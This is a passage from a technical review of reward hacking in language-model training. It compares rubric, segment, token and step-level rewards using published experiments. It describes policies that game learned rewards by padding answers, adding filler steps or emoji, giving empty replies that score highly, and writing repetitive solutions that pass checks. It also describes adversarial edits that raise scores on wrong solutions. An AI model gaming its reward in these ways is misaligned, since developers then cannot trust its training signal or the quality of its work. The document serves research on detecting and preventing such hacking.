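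The incentive to name medical items without discussing them was visible before training. When the experimenters edited the untrained model's answers, adding such a mention raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

If a group of criteria earns reward only when all of them are met, the total reward is the sum of each group's minimum score. This removes most of what the policy gains by improving only on easy criteria. Suppose a group has three equal criteria, and the policy independently meets each of two hard ones 10% of the time. Raising the success rate on the easy third criterion from 50% to 100% increases the expected reward by 17% of the group's weight if the criteria are summed, but by only 0.5% if all three must be met. The drawback is that the reward signal becomes sparser. When the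 experimenters put all the criteria into one group, every answer to the prompt received the same reward in about two-thirds of batches, so the policy could learn nothing from those batches.

The row for one overall score gives the closest available comparison between separate criteria and a single judgement. The single judgement did better on both measures, but it still depended on the checklist because the grader read the criteria before scoring. None of the three rubric studies trained a policy on an ordinary preference reward model for comparison, so they don't show whether rubrics are more or less prone to over-optimisation than the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

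The evidence gave little support to other explanations for the collapse. Answers that were 42% shorter scored 27.1 for appropriateness, which was no improvement. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.04 restored appropriateness only by keeping the policy close to the untrained model. Fine-tuning on example answers from the same dataset, without reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the data did not cause the collapse.

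The result does not hold everywhere. On science prompts, an overall score recovered little of what the sum had lost, and on writing tasks the sum raised appropriateness by 16 points. Every reward in the table left the policy well below the untrained model on appropriateness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, not physicians, applied the criteria. In science, two judges that saw no rubric disagreed almost completely about whether training had helped.

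### Changing the criteria during training

A fixed list of criteria gives the policy a fixed target, so Yang, Guo and colleagues left a random 30% or 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step. This doesn't change which answers earn more on average, but it makes the reward for exploiting a few criteria noisier. Suppose two answers each beat their rivals by 1 point, one on a single criterion and the other by 0.1 points on each of ten. If each criterion has an even chance of being left out, the variance of the lead is 0.25 for the first answer and 0.025 for the second, so the policy should learn the broad improvement more steadily.

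With half the criteria hidden, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached about the same peak gold reward as with the full rubric, but declined less afterwards. Its average gold reward late in training was 30.1% instead of 28.2% on medical prompts, and 57.4% instead of 50.4% on science prompts. On science prompts, the gold reward still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. Hiding similar criteria together worked better, because a requirement that appears in three criteria otherwise disappears only one time in eight. A method that gave more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

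Other methods rewrite the criteria. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights them during training in response to the policy's errors. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that such methods react only to exploits the policy has already produced, so it searches for weaknesses in the rubric before training starts.

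## Can segment rewards learned from whole-answer preferences curb hacking?

Segment rewards learned from whole-answer preferences can train policies that AI judges prefer, but the published experiments don't show that these rewards are harder to hack. Their main attraction is cost, since they need neither error marks from annotators nor a rubric for every prompt. Yin and colleagues, who train their segment-level model this way, report better answers without "length hacking", meaning extra length that a judge favours even though it doesn't improve the answer. Their results support the claim of better answers more strongly than the claim about length.

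### From preferences to token rewards

The method starts by cutting each answer at the points where the next token is hard to predict. At each position, a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model gives every possible next token a probability P. The entropy of these probabilities measures the model's uncertainty:

H = −Σ P(token) · log P(token).

A new segment begins wherever H exceeds a threshold, which was 1.75 in most of the experiments. With natural logarithms, that is just below the uncertainty of a choice among six equally likely tokens (log 6 = 1.79). In the Apollo 11 reply, many different words could follow the sentence about the date, so "Buzz" would probably begin a new segment. "Aldrin" is nearly certain after "Buzz", so the name stays in one segment. Thresholds from 1.75 to 2.25 gave segments of 10 to 22 tokens on average. Policies trained with these thresholds were much better than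 those trained with a threshold of 1.5, which gives shorter segments.

The reward model scores each segment of an answer, given the prompt and all the preceding text. During training, the average of these scores replaces the single whole-answer score in the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

The comparisons constrain only the average of each answer's segment scores. Scores of 2 and 0 for two segments fit a comparison as well as 0 and 2, so a single comparison can't show which segment made the answer better. The reward model has to learn this from similar segments in other answers. It was trained on about 700,000 comparisons from public datasets. Yin and colleagues chose the average after inspecting the data, where the preferred answers seemed to have better text on average. They expect other datasets to need other rules for combining segment scores.

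PPO, however, maximises the sum of the segment scores, so padding an answer raises its total reward whenever the filler scores above zero. Preference training can't determine where zero should be, because adding the same constant to every segment score leaves the differences between answers' average scores unchanged.

The zero point therefore depends on a later step called normalisation. For a whole-answer reward, developers usually subtract the average score on a reference dataset and divide by the standard deviation, which keeps PPO stable. Yin and colleagues found that a single average doesn't suit every part of an answer. Opening segments are often greetings or stock phrases with low scores, so subtracting an overall average penalises them and produces an "impolite" model. They instead let the expected score depend on position. For segment number t out of T, it is

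mean = w · log(t/T) + b,

and the standard deviation has a formula of the same form. Regression on 60,000 examples from the preference data supplies the coefficients. With invented values of w = 0.4 and b = 1, the expected score is 1.0 at the end of an answer and 0.08 a tenth of the way through. A greeting that scores 0.1 at that point ends up close to zero. Subtracting the overall average of about 0.6 would have left it at −0.5.

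Finally, the method splits each segment's normalised score evenly among its tokens. If a ten-token segment scores 2, each token gets 0.2, so the total stays the same but PPO receives a signal at every token.

This design can still reward padding. The expected scores come from answers in an existing dataset, and training should raise the policy's typical segment score above them, so extra segments can add reward. The policy also influences the number of segments, because it writes the text that the frozen model splits.

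### Better results with AI judges

Yin and colleagues trained policies with four kinds of reward and tested them on AlpacaEval 2.0. In this test, a GPT-4 model compares a policy's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline. The length-controlled win rate adjusts statistically for the judge's preference for longer answers. These are the results for Phi3-mini, a Microsoft chat model with 3.8 billion parameters:

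| Reward in training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.9% | 14.4% | 1,473 |
| Whole answer | 27.1% | 29.1% | 2,164 |
| Sentence | 25.6% | 32.9% | 2,626 |
| Segment | 31.1% | 34.5% | 2,257 |
| Token | 27.8% | 26.5% | 1,940 |

The sentence reward, which splits text at full stops, commas and other punctuation, had a higher raw win rate than the whole-answer reward but a lower length-controlled win rate. Its higher raw win rate was probably due to its answers being 21% longer.

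The segment reward beat the whole-answer reward by 4.0 points after the length adjustment. The improvement is probably real, because the same comparison gave gains of 6.8 points with Phi3.1-mini and 3.9 points with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The 4.0-point gain alone would be weak evidence, since a win rate on 805 prompts is uncertain by about 3 points in either direction and the paper gives one figure per method. The segment reward also beat the token reward on all three models.

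Finer rewards had mixed side effects on some of the team's other tests, which have known answers and so need no judge. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Phi3-mini scored 81.6% before training, 77.8% after training on the whole-answer reward and 86.7% after training on the segment reward. The token reward did slightly better, at 87.3%. However, the segment-trained policy lost about 2 points on multiple-choice tests of science and common sense, where the whole-answer policy lost almost nothing.

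### Did the answers stop growing?

Yin and colleagues base the claim about length hacking on Phi3-mini. There the segment-trained policy's answers were 4% longer than the whole-answer policy's on AlpacaEval. They were 5% shorter on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries. The other two models give a less favourable picture:

| | Phi3-mini | Phi3.1-mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate, whole answer → segment | 27.1% → 31.1% | 19.4% → 26.2% | 21.2% → 25.1% |
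| AlpacaEval characters before training | 1,473 | 1,271 | 1,221 |
| AlpacaEval characters, whole answer → segment | 2,164 → 2,257 | 1,542 → 1,795 | 2,218 → 2,264 |
| Arena-Hard tokens, whole answer → segment | 623 → 593 | 524 → 585 | 513 → 616 |

With Phi3.1-mini, segment training produced answers 16% longer than whole-answer training did on AlpacaEval and 12% longer on Arena-Hard. With Llama 3, the differences were 2% and 20%. On AlpacaEval, the segment-trained models' answers were 41% to 85% longer than those of the starting models.

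Longer answers may contain more useful information, and the length-controlled gains suggest that the segment reward brought some real improvement beyond what length explains. However, it seems to have done little to stop answers from growing longer. The adjustment also corrects only for length, so a policy that had learned a confident tone or a list format that the judge overrates would keep its advantage.

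Yin and colleagues also show an answer about the causes of earthquakes, produced during PPO training, that ends by repeating one sentence several times. Their segment model gives the repeated sentences consistently low scores, while a token-level model still gives some of the repeated tokens high scores. This shows that a segment model can learn to penalise repetition when its input includes the earlier text. But it is a single example, and it compares the segment model with a token-level model instead of a whole-answer one. A low score also has to be below zero after normalisation to discourage padding.

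### Small changes that remove the benefit

The team changed one part of the method at a time, always starting from Phi3-mini:

| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 31.1% | 2,257 |
| No normalisation | 19.6% | 2,446 |
| One mean and standard deviation for all segments | 17.3% | 2,420 |
| Mean and standard deviation of final segments only | 20.3% | 2,551 |
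| Segment's score on one token, zero on the others | 26.0% | 2,666 |
| Segment's full score repeated on every token | 26.3% | 1,795 |
| Whole-answer reward model scores each segment | 14.4% | 691 |
| Average segment score, given once at the end | 27.2% | 2,079 |

The method's gains depended on normalisation. With the three simpler versions, the win rate was close to the untrained model's 18.9% and far below the 27.1% from an ordinary whole-answer reward. The answers were also 7% to 13% longer than those from the full method. A policy that earned reward by adding segments would produce longer, worse answers like these.

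The evidence for that explanation is incomplete. Openings score low, so final segments presumably score higher, and subtracting the final segments' average should discourage padding more than the other two rules do. Yet the version that subtracts it produced the longest answers of the three. Yin and colleagues don't report the fitted means, which would show whether filler segments earned positive reward.

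How a segment's score was assigned to its tokens also mattered. Putting the score on one token and zeros on the rest gives every answer the same total as splitting it evenly, so the best policy is the same. The answers still differed in length by 18%, which must come from how PPO learns. Repeating the full score on every token changes the target, because a ten-token segment's score then counts ten times. Yin and colleagues found that very long answers in training typically contained a few extremely negative segment scores. They think the zeros diluted these penalties and repetition made them too strong.

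The version with one token per segment had the paper's highest Arena-Hard win rate, 39.1%, compared with 34.0% for the full method. Its answers on that test were 14% longer than the full method's, and these win rates are not adjusted for length. A developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would choose this version, although it scored 5 points lower than the full method on AlpacaEval after adjustment for length.

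When a whole-answer reward model scored the segments, answers shrank to less than half their original length. Such a model learns only from complete answers, so it may give unfinished ones low scores. If PPO adds up those scores, each extra segment lowers the total reward, and very short answers earn the most. This would be reward hacking by shortening answers rather than padding them. Rewarding each segment by how much it changes the score would remove that incentive.

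The last row in the table helps explain the gain. When the policy received the average of the segment scores once, at the end of the answer, it did no better than with an ordinary whole-answer reward. The segment model was therefore apparently no better at judging complete answers, and the benefit came from giving the policy a score after each segment. The comparison is imperfect, because the policy scored once at the end maximised the average of the segment scores, while the policy scored after each segment maximised their sum. Still, the result is consistent with segment rewards helping the policy learn faster, and it doesn't suggest that they are harder to exploit.

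### Final scores instead of curves

None of these results shows how quality changed as optimisation continued. The main experiments compare policies after one or two passes through the prompts, with GPT-4 models as judges. To detect over-optimisation, the team would have had to plot a gold reward against KL divergence and look for a peak. A policy that has passed its peak can still beat one that has improved more slowly, so a higher final score could come with more hacking, less hacking or the same amount.

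All the policies used a KL weight of 0.01, but the penalty may not have restrained them equally. After normalisation, a whole-answer score has a standard deviation of about 1. If an answer has 25 segments whose scores are independent and each have a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of 5. A weight of 0.01 then restrains the segment-trained policy only about as much as 0.002 would restrain the whole-answer one. The segment-trained policy may simply have moved further from its starting point, towards a peak that neither policy had reached.

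### Other sources of scores for the parts

A sentence-level reward model from 2025 also learns from preferences between whole answers, but it learns how much weight to give each sentence's score instead of weighting them all equally. In the Apollo 11 reply, the sentence scores of 0.2, 1.0 and −0.9 average 0.1. Weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 would give −0.03, because the wrong name would outweigh the correct date. Learned weights could make it harder for good sentences to offset a serious fault, but they are estimates that a policy might exploit. The evidence for the model is higher accuracy on fixed pairs of answers and good AlpacaEval results, neither of which measures hacking.

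Other methods keep an existing whole-answer reward model and divide its score among the parts of the answer. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with two of these, ABC and SCAR. ABC divides the score according to the reward model's attention weights, which control how much each token feeds into the network's output, while SCAR uses Shapley values. Chen and colleagues object that attention may not reflect what caused the score, and that Shapley values can be sensitive to noise in the reward model. Neither ABC nor SCAR adds any new judgement of quality, and dividing a fixed total leaves the best policy unchanged.

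S2T-RLHF divides an answer's score first among its sentences and then among their tokens. For each sentence, it creates up to three variants of the answer, each with one word deleted from that sentence, and the reward model scores them. From the changes in score and in the sentence's internal representation, the method estimates an influence vector, which describes how changes in that sentence affect the score. A formula from bargaining theory converts these vectors into shares that add up to 1. A small network, trained alongside the policy, then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. Training multiplies the answer's advantage by the resulting token weights, which are limited so that no token dominates.

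The weights are never negative, so every part of a well-scored answer is encouraged, including a false sentence. The false sentence can even be encouraged more than a correct one. If the influence vectors point in unrelated directions, each sentence's share is proportional to the length of its vector, whether the sentence raises or lowers the score. If deleting words from the sentence with the wrong name changes the score twice as much as deleting words from the sentence with the correct date, the wrong sentence gets twice the share of a positive advantage. A whole-answer reward would also encourage the wrong sentence, but no more than the correct one.

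Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, start from GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same advantage A. They use the reward model's gradient, which estimates how a small change at each token would affect the score. From this they calculate a number d_t, which is positive if making token t more probable should raise the score and negative if it should lower it. The token's new advantage is

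A_t = A · T · e^(A·d_t/τ) / Σ_k e^(A·d_k/τ),

where T is the number of tokens and τ controls how evenly the weights are spread. With A and τ both 1, three tokens with d values of 1, 0 and −1 receive advantages of 2.00, 0.73 and 0.27. If A is −1, they receive −0.27, −0.73 and −2.00, so the token that most lowers the score is discouraged most.

Hu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of a small update, these weights raise the reward model's score at least as much as equal weights do. The guarantee covers only the proxy reward, so it holds whether the score rises through exploits or real improvements. Attackers use similar gradients to find inputs that fool a network, so the method could plausibly lead a policy to the reward model's errors sooner.

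The methods differ in whether a bad part of a well-scored answer can lose reward:

| Method | Source of the scores for parts | Can a bad part of a good answer lose reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Segment model | New reward model trained on averages | Yes |
| Sentence model with learned weights | New reward model trained on weighted scores | Yes |
| ABC | Attention in an existing reward model | No |
| SCAR | Score changes when parts are added | Yes |
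| S2T-RLHF | Score changes when words are deleted | No, and it may be encouraged most |
| Gradient-based credit | Gradient of an existing reward model | No, but it may be encouraged less |

### What the redistribution experiments measured

Chen and colleagues trained Google's open model Gemma-2-9B with PPO against a 2-billion-parameter reward model. Late in training, the KL divergence averaged over three runs was 0.0052 for the whole-answer reward, 0.0062 when they only divided the score among sentences, 0.0084 for the full method and 0.0090 when they only refined the token weights. In their training curves, the full method finished with the highest proxy reward and the whole-answer reward with the lowest.

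They interpret this as more effective use of the reward without a collapse in training. But faster exploitation would also produce more drift and a higher proxy reward. The KL values may be too low for much over-optimisation to appear. If they are per-token averages, as is common, a 200-token answer had drifted by only about 1 to 2 nats in total.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the full method beat the whole-answer reward in about 53% of comparisons and lost in 36.5%. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, it won about 51% and lost 39.5%. Its leads over SCAR were smaller, at about 48% to 43% with GPT-4o-mini and 46% to 44% with the reward model. The larger reward model resembles a gold reward, but it belongs to the same family as the one used in training and may share its errors. The comparisons also cover only the final policies.

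Chen and colleagues argue that whole-answer rewards increase the risk of hacking, but they measured stability. They found that refining only the token weights was less stable early in training, and that token-level methods could collapse at high learning rates. Noisy updates can cause such a collapse even when the policy isn't exploiting the reward model. They acknowledge that their method can't correct a flawed reward model and may pass on its high scores for undesirable answers.

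Hu and colleagues report the training reward model's score next to results from AI judges, though they don't set out to measure hacking either. They trained base models that had received only light fine-tuning, and also tested the official instruction-tuned versions. MT-Bench is a set of conversations that a judge rates out of 10.

| Policy | Reward model's score | AlpacaEval raw win rate | MT-Bench |
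|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, official instruct version | 11.4 | 63.4% | 7.96 |
| Qwen3-14B base, equal token weights | 10.9 | 37.4% | 7.70 |
| Qwen3-14B base, gradient weights | 13.4 | 49.6% | 7.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, official instruct version | −0.3 | 11.5% | 6.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base, equal token weights | 4.6 | 9.7% | 5.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base, gradient weights | 11.8 | 12.6% | 5.78 |

In both the Qwen and Llama families, the base model trained with gradient weights gets a higher reward than the official instruct version. But the Qwen policy's win rate is 14 points lower than the instruct version's, and the Llama policy's MT-Bench score is one point lower. Reward rose more than judged quality, which suggests some hacking. The Llama policy trained with equal token weights shows the same mismatch, so gradient weights can't be the only cause.

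The gain in judged quality per extra point of reward gives a rough indication of hacking. For Llama, training with equal weights added 0.45 points of AlpacaEval win rate per point of reward, and the further reward from gradient weights added 0.39. For Qwen, the figures were 4.3 and 4.9. Gradient weights therefore seem to have raised reward without clearly changing how much of it came from hacking. Longer answers can't explain the Llama result, because answers late in training were shorter with gradient weights (498 tokens on average) than with equal weights (605).

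Hu and colleagues also tested RED, which divides the reward according to how the reward model's score changes as the answer grows. On the Qwen base model, it reached a reward of only 6.1 and a win rate of 13.2%, far below GRPO with equal weights. In theory, rewarding these changes can preserve the best policy, but training may not find that policy if the scores for unfinished answers are too inaccurate. A policy with a reward as low as RED's may avoid exploiting the reward model simply because it fails to optimise it.

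## Are step-level rewards for reasoning easier to hack?

Process reward models are easy to hack when training adds up their step scores, because a policy can get a higher total reward by writing more steps. Counting only the lowest step score delays the hacking, and checking the final answer on some problems helps further. But most of the evidence compares learned step scores with a program that checks the final answer, so it doesn't show that learned step scores are easier to hack than learned whole-answer scores.

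### DeepSeek's verdict

The best-known case against process reward models comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a first version, R1-Zero, with GRPO, verifiable rewards and a rule that rewarded the required layout. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The policy could move far from its starting point because the KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001 and DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the current one every 400 steps.

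*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reconstructs DeepSeek's project and lists the reasons DeepSeek dropped process reward models early in it. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also concluded that scoring steps with a learned model "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and requires retraining that model repeatedly.

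The difficulty of defining and judging steps is specific to process reward models, but the objection about hacking applies to any learned reward. DeepSeek used no learned rewards for reasoning tasks, whether for steps or whole answers, because it had observed hacking in large-scale training. It did use whole-answer reward models for general requests that no rule could check. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 comparisons, keeping the preferred and rejected answers similar in length to reduce length bias. Even so, it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because more training on them could lead to hacking.

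A survey of reasoning methods, *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025), draws a different lesson. It counts R1 as a success for outcome reward models and infers that process reward models are more susceptible to hacking. But R1's outcome reward for reasoning came from a rule, not from a learned model. Rewards for reasoning can differ both in what they score and in where the score comes from:

| Source of the score | One score for the answer | A score for each step |
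|---|---|---|
| Learned model | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
| Checks of final answers | Verifiable reward | Success rate of sampled continuations |

A process reward model differs from a verifiable reward in both source and granularity. If a policy hacks the process reward model but not the verifiable reward, the cause could be either the step-level scoring or the learned model's errors. A test of granularity therefore has to compare two rewards with the same source.

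### What happens when training adds up step scores

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) came close to such a test in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, on mathematics problems. Every run rewarded correct final answers. Some runs also added a learned reward, either one score for the whole solution or a score after each step. The team built both reward models from the same language model.

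The outcome reward model learned to predict whether a solution ended in the right answer. To label steps for the process reward model, the team had a language model complete each partial solution eight times, and counted the latest step as correct if any attempt succeeded. This standard is lenient because if the model solves a problem 30% of the time from some point, at least one of eight attempts succeeds 94% of the time, so a useless but harmless step will usually pass.

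These are the policies' accuracies on MATH, a set of competition problems. For greedy answers, the policy picks the most probable token at every point, while for sampled answers it draws each token at random according to its probability.

| Reward in training | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Correct answer and outcome score | 30.6% | 27.1% |
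| Correct answer and sum of step scores | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Correct answer and clipped step scores | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Correct answer and differences between step scores | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Correct answer, step scores both clipped and differenced | 31.4% | 28.2% |

The policy trained on the sum of step scores did worse than the untrained model after one pass through the data, and it kept getting worse after that. The other trained policies in the table were trained for five passes.

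The policy had learned to pad its solutions. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it began with empty steps such as "Understand pattern", then wrote steps consisting of a single word or emoji. The process reward model gave 0.12 to "ready" and 0.13 to "nothing", and the solution scored about 146 points in total. A correct answer was worth 5 points, about the same as 40 such words.

Simple corrections didn't reliably remove the incentive to pad solutions. Gao, Xu and colleagues padded correct solutions, and some padded versions still outscored the originals under a fixed penalty per step or an adjustment for length. Standardising the step scores only delayed the damage in training, with greedy accuracy falling from 29.7% after two passes to 12.4% after five.

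Two other changes worked better. Clipping subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero, so an extra step can never add reward. The other method rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets no process reward. Suppose the first three steps of a four-step solution score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Their rewards are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to 0.9, the first step's score. The rewards from the second step onwards add up to 0.8, the second step's score, so adding more steps after it can't increase its credit. The process rewards for a whole solution also can't exceed 1 point, compared with 5 for a correct answer.

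With both changes, the process reward model became safe to use here, but it raised greedy accuracy by less than one point over the correct-answer reward alone.

The experiment also doesn't settle whether step scores are inherently easier to hack. The outcome reward model contributed one score of at most 1, while the step scores could add up to any total. Once Gao, Xu and colleagues capped that total, the step scores stopped causing a collapse, so the unlimited sum seems to have mattered more than the granularity. The outcome score also wasn't tested severely, because the verifiable reward left a policy little to gain from fooling the outcome reward model while giving wrong answers.

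### Crediting only the worst step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tested whether summing step rewards causes the hacking by changing the credit rule while keeping the same process reward model. They trained the reward model, which is based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on PRM800K, a dataset of human judgements of whether individual reasoning steps are correct. It scored 57.5 out of 100 on a benchmark for finding the first error in a solution, slightly above the best earlier result they cite. An unusually poor reward model therefore can't explain the results that followed, although this one still made many mistakes.

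Standard reinforcement learning credits each step with its own reward plus all later ones. The team's method, PURE, instead credits a step with the lowest score from that point on, and gives nothing to steps that come after the worst one. With invented scores, the two rules treat a faulty solution like this:

| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes a plan | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.7 |
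| Sets up the equation | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.7 |
| Makes an error in the calculation | −0.7 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| States a conclusion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The sum encourages the plan most strongly, even though the solution is wrong. The minimum discourages everything up to and including the error, much as a failed final-answer check would.

PURE gets this effect by reweighting the scores before ordinary training code adds them up. It multiplies each score r_i by

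e^(−r_i/T) / Σ_j e^(−r_j/T).

With T at 0.1, the value Cheng and colleagues used, the error gets more than 99.99% of the weight in the example. The other rewards become almost zero, so the sum of all the rewards is close to the minimum reward.

#### Collapse at step 25, hacking at step 270

The team trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. When step scores were summed, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25. By step 80, its average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. Adding checks of the final answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse, which again came at step 25.

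With the minimum rule, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, but at step 270 the share of correct answers fell sharply while the process reward rose. This over-optimisation was measured against known answers rather than a gold reward model. Cheng and colleagues saw hacking in every experiment that used only process rewards.

Adding a verifiable reward on about 800 of the 8,000 problems kept training stable under the minimum rule. Most of the training signal still came from the process reward model, but a policy that produced worthless text would lose reward on the checked problems, which it could not distinguish from the others.

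The comparison between the sum and the minimum is good evidence about the credit rule, because both methods used the same reward model and starting policy. It doesn't show how a learned whole-answer score would have performed, since the team didn't train a policy on one.

#### Three ways to exploit the scores

When step rewards were summed, the policy learned to plan and then stop without solving the problem. The process reward model gave planning steps high scores, while attempts at a solution risked low scores, so planning received the most credit, as in the table above.

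The policy learned to put a very long text into a single step, which left the process reward model with no separate steps to judge. This happened because the team used an unsuitable baseline, the expected reward that training subtracts to get the advantage. They subtracted an average step reward at every step, so when two answers had equal total process rewards, the one with more steps lost more. Spreading the baseline over tokens removed the incentive. The exploit came from the training algorithm and would have existed even with accurate step scores.

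At step 270, the policy hacked the process reward by giving replies that contained no solution. It wrote "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all, and received a high reward. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the reward model scoring each step using only the text up to that step, so the score can't reflect that no solution will follow. The minimum rule contributes too, because a reply with no errors has no low score. They suggest that a reward model that writes out an assessment before scoring might catch such replies, but they didn't test one.

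#### How good were the trained policies?

These are the average scores on the five benchmarks:

| Starting model | Before training | Process rewards only | Verifiable rewards only | Process rewards, plus verifiable rewards on 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

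The process-only policies appear to perform as well as those trained on verifiable rewards, but the scores come from the best checkpoint saved during each run. If a run later collapsed, its best checkpoint came from before the collapse. A developer who relied on process rewards because the answers were unknown couldn't pick that checkpoint, since the process reward was still rising when the policy failed.

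The combined reward's advantage is also less secure than the averages suggest. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it beat verifiable rewards alone by 5.0 points on average, but 4.5 of those points came from AMC23. AMC23 has only 40 problems, of which the combined policy solved 33, compared with 24 for verifiable rewards alone. The combined policy did slightly worse on AIME 2024.

Policies that used process rewards needed about 30% as many training steps to match the accuracy of the policy trained on verifiable rewards alone. This fits the theoretical prediction that finer rewards help a policy find improvements sooner. The early collapse when rewards were summed suggests that finer rewards can also help a policy find exploits sooner.

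#### Repetition that passed the check

Even with the combined reward, training of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards. The collapse came at step 365, only five updates after the first warning signs. The policy had begun to write long, repetitive solutions. The checking program accepted those that ended in the right answer, and the process reward model didn't penalise the repetition, probably because its training data contained nothing like it.

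The team then tried giving no verifiable reward to correct but highly repetitive solutions. This helped little, because the policy learned forms of repetition that their detector missed. Verifiable rewards on a tenth of the problems kept training stable in the main experiments, but not at every weight.

### When the process score is the only reward

Summing step scores can't explain every failure. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained policies against two public process reward models without adding up the step scores. Skywork's model estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, so they used its score after the last step. Qwen's model is designed to find the first error, so they used its lowest step score. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems.

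| | Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Score used as the reward | Last step | Lowest step |
| Process score | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Reached 1.0 within 100 steps |
| Accuracy on the training problems | Peaked at 3–4% | Fell to 0% |
| What the policy wrote | Elaborate but flawed reasoning | One sentence announcing a solution |

With the Qwen reward model, every answer became "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mathematics and therefore no mathematical error. Cheng and colleagues' experiment produced nearly the same exploit, empty replies, with a different process reward model. Both teams took the minimum of the step rewards, which suggests that this rule makes the exploit likely.

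The Skywork policy's answers at least resembled solutions, so Tiwari and colleagues tested how much of its gain in process score depended on wording. They took its answers to AIME 2025 problems it hadn't trained on and reworded them without changing the mathematics. The average process score was 0.246 for the untrained policy, 0.641 for the trained policy and 0.472 for the trained policy's reworded answers. Rewording therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, which the team attributes to style. The remaining 57% may not be real improvement either, because accuracy on the training problems had stayed near zero.

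The low accuracy is weaker evidence against the reward model than it appears. The starting policy could solve almost none of these problems, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce, and even a reward model that scored every step perfectly might not have raised accuracy much. Tiwari and colleagues report no run with a verifiable reward, which would have shown what this policy could achieve. A stronger policy might have improved for a while before hacking the score, as Cheng and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models did. The collapse to a single empty sentence is stronger evidence against the reward model, because a model that judged reasoning well would not have given that sentence a perfect score.

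Tests on edited solutions support the suspicion that these reward models measure only part of what matters. Rewording a solution or changing its length barely affected the scores. But deleting the question lowered the Qwen model's score by only 0.07 on average, and the score of Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model by 0.20. If a solution scores almost as highly without the question, the score can't depend much on whether the solution answers it. Tiwari and colleagues also searched for strings of tokens that raise the scores of flawed solutions. The search was very successful against the smallest reward model but had little or no success against the two larger ones.

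They suggest combining process reward models that have different weaknesses. Skywork's model might give the empty sentence a low score, since it estimates the chance of success instead of detecting errors. They didn't train a policy against both models, so it is unknown whether that training would produce text that gets undeservedly high scores from both.

### Padding a wrong solution

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, show how much the rule for combining scores can matter when the reward model stays the same. They took correct solutions and ran an automated search for edits that made the final answer wrong but raised the Qwen process reward model's score. The search tried 45 edits of different kinds and sizes for each solution and scoring rule.

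On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, 44 edits succeeded when a solution's score was the average of its step scores, and only 1 succeeded when it was the minimum. The successful edits typically changed the final answer and then added fluent steps presented as verification. These steps scored above the solution's average and so raised it, but adding steps can't raise the minimum.

Shihab and Afrin repeated the search with plainer edits to test whether the false claims of verification mattered. All 47 successes came from two kinds of padding, neither of which contained any deception. Corrupting arithmetic, dropping steps and swapping numbers never succeeded.

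The minimum gave less protection on MATH-500, a set of harder problems. There the search found 41 successful edits under the average and 19 under the minimum, though the largest gain was 0.232 under the average and only 0.020 under the minimum. Even under the average, large gains were uncommon. On GSM8K, 17% of the problems had at least one successful edit, but only 4% had one that raised the score by more than 0.1. Edits never raised the score from a second process reward model, from the RLHFlow project, by more than 0.005.

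Fine-tuning the Qwen model on successful edits reduced the problem. On 54 held-out solutions, the number with a successful edit fell from 8 to between 2 and 4, depending on the run, but the largest remaining gain was more than half the original maximum. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen edits worked at least as well, so a developer might not need an elaborate search for edits.

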